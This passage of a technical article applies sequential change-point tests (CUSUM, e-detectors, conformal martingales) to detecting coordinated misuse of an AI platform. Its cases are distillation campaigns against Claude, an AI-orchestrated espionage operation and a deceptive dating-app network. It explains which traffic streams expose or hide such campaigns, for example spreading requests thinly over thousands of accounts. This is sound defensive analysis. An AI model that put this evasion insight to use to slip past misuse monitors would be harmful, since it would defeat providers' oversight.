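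The choice of c affects speed but not the guarantee. Doubling it to 60 cuts the e-CUSUM's delay from 25 hours to 14, but if the baseline is really 0.016, the false alarm comes after 158 hours instead of 310. Larger bets also lose more in hours when the share is low, which matters on small streams where the share varies a lot from hour to hour. A provider that doesn't know how large a campaign to expect can run several e-detectors with different values of c and monitor their average, which Shin and colleagues show is also an e-detector. With c at 10, 30 and 60, the average would reach 10,000 after about 16 hours. Monitoring whichever of the three is highest at each hour would generally break the guarantee.

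Some e-detectors avoid a fixed ceiling by comparing two streams. Shin and colleagues describe one whose baseline class requires only that both streams have the same distribution, which may drift over time. A provider could compare the scores of requests from new and long-standing accounts, much as the SYN-flood test compared two kinds of packet. But new customers probably use a model differently from old ones even without misuse, and the test would eventually detect that difference.

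### Ranks and exchangeability

Conformal test martingales assume that the measurements are exchangeable, rather than that their distribution is known. Measurements are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with the cards in a shuffled deck. Independent measurements from any one distribution are exchangeable, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable too.

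The test uses only ranks. The conformal p-value of the latest measurement is the share of all measurements so far that are below it, with a random number to break ties. Each measurement counts as tied with itself, so the highest of 100 gets a p-value between 0.99 and 1. If the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the traffic. The provider can therefore bet against uniformity by choosing a function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 and multiplying its money by f(p) each hour. To detect a rise, it might choose f(p) = p + ½, which multiplies the money by up to 1.5 for a high rank and by as little as 0.5 for a low one. The resulting wealth is a conformal test martingale, and *Testing randomness* (2019) explains how to run CUSUM on it.

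Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) proved in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* that, with the right choice of f, this test has exactly the same false-alarm behaviour as an ordinary CUSUM that uses the true baseline. In the standard example, the provider would convert each p-value to the matching standard normal quantile, so that 0.84 becomes about 1, and apply the usual allowance of 0.5 and threshold of 5. The ARL would be about 931 for any exchangeable stream, whatever its distribution.

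A daily cycle breaks the assumption, because busy hours follow one another instead of falling in random order. Suppose a provider multiplies its money by 1.9 whenever a measurement ranks in the top half and by 0.1 otherwise. In an exchangeable stream, twelve given hours in a row all rank in the top half with probability 1 in 4,096, but a smooth daily cycle produces such a run every day. Eleven such hours multiply the money by more than 1,000, so a test with a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 hours would raise a false alarm daily. The provider could rank each hour only against the same hour in earlier weeks, but steady growth in traffic would still produce a run of high ranks.

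Even when the stream is exchangeable before the campaign, the evidence weakens as the campaign continues. The campaign's own measurements join the ranking, so later ones no longer stand out, and the provider's money grows more slowly or stops growing. Vovk and colleagues call this decay. For streams of zeros and ones, they proved that the test performs reasonably well compared with ordinary CUSUM for a period on the order of the square root of the number of baseline measurements. With a year of hourly data, that is roughly 94 hours. The theorem would not cover a small campaign that took weeks to detect.

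Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, found another source of delay. A provider that doesn't know what a campaign will look like may divide its money among several betting functions. All of them tend to lose during a long quiet period, and most of the remaining money ends up with the function that lost least, even though that function may be useless against the campaign. They constructed cases where the delay grows with the square root of the guaranteed ARL instead of its logarithm, so quadrupling the ARL would double the delay. They fix this by starting a fresh copy of the whole mixture at every measurement. For long ARLs, this brings the delay back to about log(ARL) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the best possible rate. But the method still assumes independent measurements from a single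 distribution before the change, so it doesn't solve the problem of the daily cycle.

### Testing against every possible baseline

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes the need for a ceiling in a different way. It covers the case where a provider can't say in advance which distributions are ordinary and which indicate a campaign. The provider might know only that the flagged share has some stable mean, and want to detect any lasting rise or fall in it.

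Their method bets separately against every candidate baseline. For a flagged share, the candidates are all possible means between 0 and 1. Against each candidate, the provider stakes a new dollar every hour and adds up the holdings, as with the e-SR. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these totals reaches the threshold A. If there has been no change, the true baseline is one of the candidates. The smallest total can't exceed the total for that candidate, so the method is an e-detector with an ARL of at least A.

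The method needs data from before the campaign. Once a campaign has raised the share to 0.030, the new measurements fit a candidate baseline of 0.030, and only the older measurements can rule that baseline out. If the campaign began soon after monitoring did, no test of this kind could detect it reliably.

Dropping the ceiling requires assuming that the baseline stays constant. The main results require independent, identically distributed measurements before the change, and again after it. An appendix extends the method to a stream that switches between two states with fixed probabilities, such as busy and quiet hours that tend to persist. For bounded measurements like a flagged share, the false-alarm guarantee needs only a constant conditional mean, but a daily cycle violates even that. The non-partitioned test would also treat a lasting rise from 0.010 to 0.012 as a change, which a ceiling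 of 0.015 would allow.

In one simulation, the mean of bounded data rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Bets against the known old mean took a median of 153 measurements to reach a threshold of 100,000 when the data were zeros and ones, but only 28 when the values clustered around the mean. A conservative version of the full detector, which had to learn the old mean from about 3,500 earlier zeros and ones, took 314.

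### The cost in delay

All these tests are slower than a CUSUM with the right distributions. The table below compares detection delays when the mean of normally distributed data rises. Saha and Ramdas simulated the delays in the two columns on the right, with 500 measurements before the change and a guaranteed ARL of 1,000. Repeated confidence sequences are an earlier method that also works without a known baseline mean. The delays in the CUSUM column come from Siegmund's approximation, for a CUSUM designed separately for each shift, with an ARL of 1,000.

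| Rise in standard deviations | CUSUM, distributions known | Non-partitioned e-detector | Repeated confidence sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.50 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2.00 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The e-detector takes 50% to 65% longer than CUSUM to detect a change. The extra delay seems modest for a method that doesn't need to know the mean before or after the change, although the test did use the correct standard deviation.

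Shin and colleagues found a smaller gap in a simulation where the probability of a one rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in a stream of zeros and ones. They gave CUSUM both probabilities and tuned its threshold by simulation for an ARL of exactly 500, and its worst average delay was 91.3 measurements. A CUSUM that estimated the new probability, also with a tuned threshold, took 123.7. The e-SR's delay fell between the two, even though it used the untuned threshold of 500. When the change came close to measurement 500, the e-SR was faster than the CUSUM given both probabilities, probably because its total had built up before the change. The researchers stopped every run at measurement 1,000, so the averages may understate the longest delays.

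The gap can be far wider when only a ceiling on the mean is known. In the flagged-share example, suppose the platform handles 10,000 requests an hour and the classifier flags each one independently with probability 0.015. The hourly share then has a standard deviation of 0.0012, so a rise to 0.030 is about 12 standard deviations. A CUSUM designed for that rise would almost certainly detect it in the first hour, compared with 25 hours for the e-CUSUM.

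Better design can't close most of that gap. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved that when the required ARL is long, no test that guarantees it for a whole class can have a worst-case delay appreciably shorter than log(ARL) divided by the divergence between the campaign and the most similar baseline in the class. They also constructed a test that achieves this limit. With a ceiling of 0.015, the class includes a baseline in which a coin toss each hour makes the share either 0 or 0.030. A steady campaign at 0.030 looks like that baseline with every toss landing heads. Ruling out the baseline at 10,000 to 1 takes about 13 heads in a row, so the delay is about 13 hours, even though the provider will probably never see such a baseline.

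However, CUSUM's actual ARL may be shorter than the one its threshold is meant to guarantee, even though it has a shorter delay. Suppose the flagged share has a standard deviation of 0.003 because customers' activities vary from hour to hour. The provider has set the CUSUM threshold at 9.21, which would guarantee an ARL of 10,000 hours if the classifier flagged requests independently. A single hour with a share of 0.023 would trigger an alarm, and normally distributed shares would reach that level about once every 250 hours. The e-CUSUM would keep its guarantee of 10,000 hours, provided the conditional mean stayed at or below 0.015. In the recorded traffic from the University of Michigan, false alarms were also more than five times as frequent as expected under a normal model.

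Shin and colleagues' simulation can't show how often this happens, because its data matched CUSUM's model exactly. The reply is also weaker if the provider measures the spread of its own traffic. A CUSUM designed for a standard deviation of 0.003 would still detect the rise to 0.030 within an hour or two, because that rate is five standard deviations above the baseline.

An e-detector can use that knowledge too. Suppose the provider is willing to assume that, given the past, the share has a mean of at most 0.015 and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. This allows for considerably more scatter than the 0.003 in the example and excludes the coin-toss baseline. The multiplier becomes

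L_n = exp(b(X_n − 0.015) − b² × 0.005² / 2)

where b is the size of the bet. With the best choice of b, the delay for the same campaign is two or three hours, and the guarantee of 10,000 hours covers every baseline that meets the two conditions. But the provider now has to defend a limit on bursts as well as a ceiling on the mean, and the public traffic traces don't include the flagged shares that it would need to check either one.

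## The distillation campaigns against Claude, read as a change-point problem

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published figures on distillation campaigns against its Claude models and has attributed the campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies. Most of the figures are totals, with an occasional peak or number of accounts, so nobody outside Anthropic can run a change-point test on the traffic itself. But they show roughly how large a change a test would have had to detect.

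### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign. The letter accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly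 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

The June and September counts cover overlapping periods but are hard to reconcile. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, and the daily average more than tripled, from about 640,000 to about 2.2 million. Anthropic may instead have found earlier Alibaba traffic that it had missed in June. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, so they can't be used to date the campaign's growth.

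Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times published Chen and Zhang's (2026) report on the letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The report quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and said the accusations were meant to curb China's progress. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate training method but objects to companies doing it covertly and without permission. In September it also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes no reply from any of the companies Anthropic named in September.

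All the counts are Anthropic's own. In February, the company based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on other firms that had seen the same operators. CyberScoop notes that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week as the September report, which supports the general accusation more than any particular total. The counts also cover only campaigns that Anthropic detected, and the ones it missed may have been smaller or looked more like ordinary traffic.

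### One campaign in two streams

Anthropic doesn't publish its daily traffic, so this example uses its figure of 3 million exchanges a day and assumes the rest. Suppose the whole platform handles 1 billion exchanges a day, and that after the provider removes the weekly cycle and long-term trend, the daily counts vary with a standard deviation of 2%, or 20 million. Suppose also that this variation is independent from day to day and normally distributed.

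An extra 3 million exchanges a day is then a shift of 3/20, or 0.15 standard deviations. The best allowance for a shift of that size is half of it, 0.075. For an ARL of 1,000 days, Siegmund's approximation requires

(exp(0.15b) − 0.15b − 1) / (2 × 0.075²) = 1,000

which gives b ≈ 18.0 and a threshold of about 16.9. The average detection delay is

(exp(−0.15b) + 0.15b − 1) / (2 × 0.075²) ≈ 158 days

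May to July is only 92 days. The delay is also optimistic, because it assumes the campaign ran at its peak rate from the first day. Spread over 92 days, 151 million exchanges average about 1.6 million a day, and a CUSUM designed for that shift would take about 292 days to detect it.

A better test wouldn't solve this, even if the provider knew the campaign's exact start and end dates and added up the traffic between them. The campaign would add 151 million exchanges to the 92-day total, but the standard deviation of that total is about 192 million. Ordinary traffic would exceed its expected total by at least 151 million in about one 92-day period out of five. The provider would also need an extremely accurate baseline, since a platform of this size growing by 1% a month would see its daily traffic rise by 3 million exchanges every nine days.

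Now suppose the provider sorts exchanges by topic, and the whole campaign falls in a cluster that normally has 10 million exchanges a day with a standard deviation of 3%, or 300,000. These numbers are also assumed. The same 3 million exchanges are now a shift of 10 standard deviations. The standard CUSUM would add about 9.5 on the first day, exceeding its threshold of 5 and raising an alarm. Even at the average rate of 1.6 million a day, it would raise an alarm on the first or second day.

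The choice of stream matters far more than the choice of test. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations, an e-detector took 50% to 65% longer to detect a change than a CUSUM that knew the distributions. Monitoring the cluster instead of the whole platform cuts the delay from 158 days to one.

The next table applies both streams to the campaigns for which Anthropic gave a total and a period in September. The daily averages follow from those figures, but the shifts, measured in standard deviations, also depend on the assumed streams.

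| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Shift, platform | Shift, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
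| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

On the cluster stream, the standard CUSUM would detect DeepSeek's traffic in two or three days and Moonshot's in about two weeks. It would need about 21 days on average to detect Zhipu's, longer than the 17 days Anthropic counted. It would almost certainly miss Xiaomi's campaign. Detecting that one would require a much narrower stream or a different kind of evidence.

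### How much depends on the assumptions

If the platform handled 100 million exchanges a day instead of 1 billion, with the same 2% standard deviation, Alibaba's peak traffic would shift the daily count by 1.5 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with an ARL of 1,000 days would detect it in about five days. A platform-wide count might therefore be enough for a smaller provider to detect a campaign as large as Alibaba's.

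The cluster also has to be narrow. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign targeted agentic tasks (which the model works through in many steps, using tools), software engineering and other long tasks, and many ordinary customers use Claude for the same things. If the cluster were all of software engineering, assuming 200 million exchanges a day and a standard deviation of 3%, the campaign's peak traffic would shift the daily count by only half a standard deviation. Detection would take about 31 days, by which time the operator would have collected 93 million answers.

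Distillation traffic tends to be repetitive. In February, Anthropic listed high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of an attack, and its September report describes fixed wording in Alibaba's requests. A cluster based on similar wording could be much narrower than one based on subject, but the provider would need to form it before knowing what the wording was, for example by automatically grouping similar requests each day. If the grouping split the campaign evenly among ten clusters of 10 million exchanges, each would shift by one standard deviation, which takes about ten days to detect.

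Counting tokens instead of exchanges could also help. Suppose an average exchange on the platform uses 2,000 tokens, but one in the campaign uses 10,000 because the tasks are long. The campaign would then be 0.3% of exchanges but 1.5% of tokens. If daily token counts, like exchange counts, had a standard deviation of 2%, the shift would be 0.75 standard deviations instead of 0.15, and the average delay would fall from 158 days to about 17. The token figures are assumptions, and a few large customers with long tasks could make token counts more variable than exchange counts.

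The provider also needs a period without campaigns to estimate its baseline, and there were few in 2026. By Anthropic's dates, some part of the Alibaba campaign was under way from 22 April to the end of July, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were active during the same months. A provider that estimated the cluster's baseline in July could count several million campaign exchanges a day as normal. It might do better to estimate the baseline from verified customers.

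Unlike monitoring individual accounts, a topic count has the advantage of not depending on who sends the requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A monitor of individual accounts would register thousands of streams ending and thousands of new ones beginning, but the cluster's total would stay high. Anthropic could therefore use the total to check whether a ban had worked, since it would fall by 10 standard deviations if Alibaba's peak traffic ended. The total couldn't identify the operator, however, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

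Traffic per account differed greatly between campaigns. At the peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. A test run on each account separately might detect Alibaba's rate but would probably miss Moonshot's.

### Accounts that act together

Volume would have been almost useless for finding the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had arrived on one day, they would have equalled only half a standard deviation of the assumed cluster's daily count. Anthropic instead noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts.

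A provider can turn coordinated timing into a stream of data by counting, each hour, the pairs of accounts that send requests in the same minute. Suppose 50 accounts in a cluster each send one batch of requests an hour, at a random minute. They form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same minute. About 20 pairs an hour therefore coincide, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If one operator controls ten of the accounts and sends all their batches in the same minute, the 45 pairs among those ten always coincide. The expected count rises to about 65, an increase of nearly ten standard deviations, although the number of requests hasn't changed.

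Honest customers' software also sends requests at the same time, because many scheduled jobs run on the hour. If this happens every day, the pattern becomes part of the baseline. But a popular new tool that starts jobs at the same minute for thousands of customers would cause an alarm, and the provider would need other evidence, such as whether the accounts share payment methods, to distinguish it from a campaign.

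### A new model in the middle of a campaign

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Legitimate customers also move to new models, so the campaign's traffic changed at the same time as the baseline.

Daily counts of traffic to the old model, the new model, or both combined would not help detect MiniMax's move from one to the other. Suppose MiniMax was sending the old model 200,000 exchanges a day and moved 90,000 of them, while legitimate customers were sending it 100 million a day and moved 10 million on the first day. These figures are hypothetical, except that Anthropic says MiniMax moved "nearly half" of its traffic. Traffic to the old model would fall by 10.09 million exchanges, and less than 1% of that fall would come from the campaign. The new model has no history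 from which to estimate a baseline, and the campaign's move cancels out in the combined traffic.

Comparing customers is more promising, because the launch affects all of them on the same day. The provider could group accounts that share payment details or infrastructure, then calculate how much of each group's traffic moved in the first 24 hours. If a typical group moved 10% and MiniMax's moved 45%, MiniMax's would stand out. But a legitimate company with one product can move all its traffic by changing one setting. If 2% of 10,000 legitimate groups moved at least 45%, there would be 200 of them for every campaign like MiniMax's, so the provider could use the comparison to shorten a list of suspects but not to justify a ban.

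Anthropic didn't say what first drew its attention to the campaign, so it isn't clear whether it noticed the move as it happened or reconstructed it later from the records of accounts it already suspected. The episode shows how quickly a distiller can respond to a launch, but it doesn't show that a monitor can detect the response.

Some other changes coincided with the distillers' product schedules. Anthropic used MiniMax's public product roadmap to confirm the timing of MiniMax's campaign. According to the September report, most of Xiaomi's campaign began just as a free trial of one of Xiaomi's own models was ending. A provider could watch for such dates and lower its threshold around them. On a daily stream, lowering the standard CUSUM's threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10.3 days to 8.3. It also shortens the ARL from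 938 days to 338, but if the lower threshold applies for only two weeks, the chance of a false alarm in those two weeks rises from about 1.5% to 4%. The gain is modest and depends on competitors keeping to their announced schedules.

### An espionage campaign with about thirty targets

Some coordinated misuse does great harm with very little traffic. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

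According to the report, activity peaked at "thousands of requests", arriving at several per second. If we assume the busiest day had 5,000 requests, that would be 0.00025 standard deviations of the assumed platform-wide count and 0.017 standard deviations of the cluster count. At three requests a second, all 5,000 would take less than half an hour. These operators needed only enough answers to get into a network and copy what they found, far fewer than the millions a distiller needs.

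They also worked too quickly for a daily test. In one illustrative sequence, Anthropic describes one to four hours of autonomous work to find a weakness and gain access, with two to ten minutes of human review. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort data. Together, the two stages could take less than half a day, so a daily count might not be complete until after the data had been taken. Even with hourly data, the standard CUSUM takes about ten hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

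A much narrower stream might work. Suppose the provider counts the outside networks that Claude is actively probing each hour, and the count normally follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20. An operation that probed 30 more at once would raise the count by 6.7 standard deviations, enough to trigger an alarm in the first hour. The baseline of 20 is an assumption, and real security firms also probe many networks at once when they test their clients' defences. Someone would therefore have to check, within hours of an alarm, whether the networks' owners had given permission.

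Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that some evidence accumulated over time. It doesn't give the detection method or the operation's start date, and without the start date nobody can calculate the detection delay. The company has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and is prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

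Other campaigns fall between these extremes. Anthropic's September report describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play fictional people, sending roughly 2.36 million messages over two weeks without telling users they were talking to a machine. That is about 169,000 messages a day, an increase of 0.56 standard deviations for the assumed cluster, and the standard CUSUM would take about 30 days to detect it. Individual exchanges looked like ordinary role-play and didn't reveal the deception. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse.

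### The October 2026 defences

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the text in which Claude works through a problem before answering.

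The reduction is an internal estimate, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers found a method it didn't recognise, the estimate would overstate the reduction. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

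A 99% cut in stolen reasoning tokens also doesn't reduce what a distiller can learn by 99%. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), models trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while models trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Summaries are less useful for training, but a distiller might still collect them in large numbers.

The defences combine limits on access to Claude's reasoning, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits or bans for accounts that keep trying. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. At Alibaba's peak rate of about 860 exchanges per account per day, an account that lasted two hours would collect about 70 exchanges. An operator would then need some 42,000 new accounts a day to keep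 collecting 3 million exchanges daily.

Radar Digital and 许 both report a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifiers. On the assumed platform, the classifiers could wrongly block up to a million requests a day. The real number is probably much lower, because they run only on certain models and 0.1% is an upper limit.

The share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how much distillation is going on. Suppose the classifiers block 90% of a campaign's 3 million daily requests, along with a million legitimate ones. About 27% of the blocked requests are then legitimate. If the defences deter the campaign so that it sends only a tenth as many requests, that share rises to 79%, even though the classifiers still block the same million legitimate requests.

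That cost includes money, because a developer whose request is wrongly blocked may pay for it and get no answer. Radar Digital reports that since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude replies, including suspected distillation, in categories where it records a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts opened on the API since 31 August also can't edit some of the earlier context in a conversation, and some developers have had to update their software. 许 writes that Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning away distillers.

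Blocking also makes a campaign harder to detect if the provider counts only the answers it delivers. A 90% to 99% reduction would shrink a campaign of 3 million requests a day to between 30,000 and 300,000. In the assumed cluster, that is a shift of 0.1 to 1 standard deviations, and detecting it with an ARL of 1,000 days would take from about ten days to eight months. The provider should therefore count requests as they arrive, including those it blocks.

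The blocked requests might be an even better stream to monitor. Suppose the classifiers wrongly block, on average, 10,000 of the cluster's 10 million ordinary requests a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A small campaign that sent 10,000 requests a day and had 90% of them blocked would shift this stream by nine standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the cluster's total traffic. These figures are assumptions too, and the stream would miss any campaign whose requests the classifiers let through.

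## One test per account or one for the platform

A provider can test each account separately or test the total traffic across all accounts. Separate tests show which accounts changed, but a large platform needs so many of them that false alarms become frequent. A test on the total can detect a campaign spread too thinly for separate tests to catch, but small changes in traffic that all accounts share can hide the campaign.

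Suppose a platform has 1 million accounts and counts each one's requests every hour. It subtracts each account's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all the accounts are on the same scale. Suppose also that the counts are normally distributed and independent from hour to hour. The delays below come from Siegmund's approximation unless stated otherwise.

### A million separate tests

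If a platform has about a million accounts and each has its own CUSUM with an ARL of 1 million hours, or 114 years, the platform still has about one false alarm an hour. To reduce that to one a month, each test needs an ARL of 720 million hours, which raises its threshold on the log-likelihood scale by log(720), or about 6.6. A shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the statistic each hour, so detection takes about 13 hours longer, 37 instead of 24.

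Correlation between accounts does little harm to this calculation. Pollak (2021) proved in *A Rule of Thumb* that when ARLs are long, CUSUMs on correlated streams raise false alarms at nearly independent times. A run of high values that sets off one test is usually too weak in a correlated stream to set off that stream's test. In simulations with 100 streams, Pollak raised an overall alarm once ten had signalled, aiming for an ARL of 2,500. Correlation made false alarms rarer, as the actual ARL was 2,534 with independent streams, 2,753 with a correlation of 0.4 and 6,964 with a correlation of 0.9. The theorem requires independence over time and a known baseline for each stream.

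Separate tests do badly when a campaign spreads its traffic thinly. Suppose an operator uses 3,500 accounts, about as many as Anthropic counted at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, and each account's traffic shifts by 0.3 standard deviations. With an ARL of 720 million hours, a typical account's test takes about 360 hours to raise an alarm. The fastest of the 3,500 tests would raise one after four or five days, but that alarm would identify only one account.

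### Adding the accounts together

The total over a million independent accounts has a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000. The campaign adds 3,500 × 0.3 = 1,050, so the total shifts by 1.05 standard deviations. A single CUSUM on the total, with an ARL of one month, detects this in about nine hours. (If the provider set the thresholds from the e^h bound instead, the delays would be about 12 hours for the total and 450 for a typical account.)

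The next table sends the same extra traffic through different numbers of accounts.

| Accounts in the campaign | Shift in each, in standard deviations | Delay for a typical account's test | Delay for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 3 | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| 3,500 | 0.3 | 360 hours | 9 hours |
| 35,000 | 0.03 | 3 years | 9 hours |

Spreading a campaign's traffic over more accounts hides it from the separate tests but not from the test on the total. Since the provider doesn't know in advance which kind of campaign to expect, it could run both kinds of test and allow each an average of one false alarm every two months. Doubling the ARL this way would add only about an hour to the detection delay of the test on the total.

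### A correlation of 0.0001

The nine-hour delay depends on the accounts being independent. Suppose instead that a shared influence, such as a daily cycle that the provider hasn't fully removed, moves every account up or down together by about a hundredth of its standard deviation. Any two accounts then have a correlation of 0.01², or 0.0001. To find a correlation that small by comparing two accounts, the provider would need more than 10,000 years of hourly data. But a million accounts form so many pairs that the variance of the total becomes

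N + N(N − 1)ρ ≈ 1,000,000 + 100,000,000 = 101,000,000

where N is the number of accounts and ρ the correlation. The standard deviation is now about 10,050 instead of 1,000, so the campaign shifts the total by only 0.10 standard deviations. With an ARL of one month, detection takes about 200 hours instead of nine.

A correlation of this size is plausible. Suppose accounts are similar in size and the standard deviation of each account's daily count is twice its mean. If the accounts were independent, the platform's daily total would vary by 0.2%. A correlation of 0.0001 raises that to 2%, the figure assumed earlier for a platform handling a billion exchanges a day.

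A larger platform has the same problem. If the platform and the campaign both grew tenfold, the shift would rise from 1.05 to 3.3 standard deviations if accounts were independent, but it would stay at 0.10 with the correlation between accounts.

A lasting change in demand affects a single test of the platform's total much more than separate tests for each account. If every account's mean rises permanently by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the total rises by 10,000. A test of the total that assumes accounts are independent treats this as a shift of ten standard deviations and raises an alarm in the first hour. The million separate tests, designed for a shift of one standard deviation, would together raise a false alarm about every 21 days instead of every 30.

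Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, acknowledge that methods for many streams usually assume independence. They suggest modelling ordinary behaviour first and monitoring the residuals. But if the provider does this by subtracting the platform's average from every account, the residuals always add up to zero, and the campaign disappears from the total along with the shared movement.

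Comparing two groups of accounts avoids this. Suppose half the accounts belong to verified customers and the campaign uses only the other half. Subtracting one half's average from the other's cancels the shared movement, and the campaign again shifts the result by 1.05 standard deviations. But the two halves have to respond almost equally to demand. If demand moves one half by 0.011 standard deviations and the other by 0.009, the shift falls to 0.74 standard deviations.

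### Mei's sum and Xie and Siegmund's mixture

The plain total includes the full random variation of every account, though most have nothing to do with the campaign. Other methods give more weight to the streams that seem to have changed.

The simplest platform-wide test runs a CUSUM on each account's stream and raises an alarm when the largest statistic crosses a threshold, just as running a separate test on each account would. This method performs poorly when a change affects many streams, according to *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023).

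Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding up the CUSUM statistics instead. If W₁, …, W_K are the current statistics for K accounts, the alarm comes when

W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K ≥ d

Each account's statistic resets at zero, so a quiet account can't cancel evidence from a busy one. Mei proved that, as the required ARL grows, this method has the shortest possible delay for every combination of affected streams. The result assumes that the streams are independent and that the provider knows their distributions before and after the change. The streams don't all have to change at once, so the method suits a campaign that adds accounts gradually.

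At practical ARLs, however, the unaffected accounts' statistics still add random variation to the sum. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, tried to suppress this variation by assuming that a change affects some fraction p₀ of the streams. For each possible starting time, they calculate how far each stream has risen since then, as a number U of standard deviations, with falls counted as zero. They then add up

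log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2))

over all streams, take the largest total over the possible starting times, and compare it with a threshold. With p₀ at 0.1, a stream that has risen by one standard deviation contributes only 0.06, while one that has risen by four contributes 5.7. The method therefore nearly ignores small rises. It doesn't need to know how large the change will be, but it assumes that the measurements are normal and independent, both over time and between streams.

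Xie and Siegmund give an approximate formula for the ARL, not a guaranteed minimum. For one threshold, the formula gave an ARL of 5,000 and simulation gave 4,968. They compared the methods on 100 simulated streams, with ARLs of about 5,000 and a shift of one standard deviation. The table shows the average delays, in measurements.

| Streams affected, out of 100 | Largest single statistic | Mei's sum | Mixture with p₀ = 0.1 |
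|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

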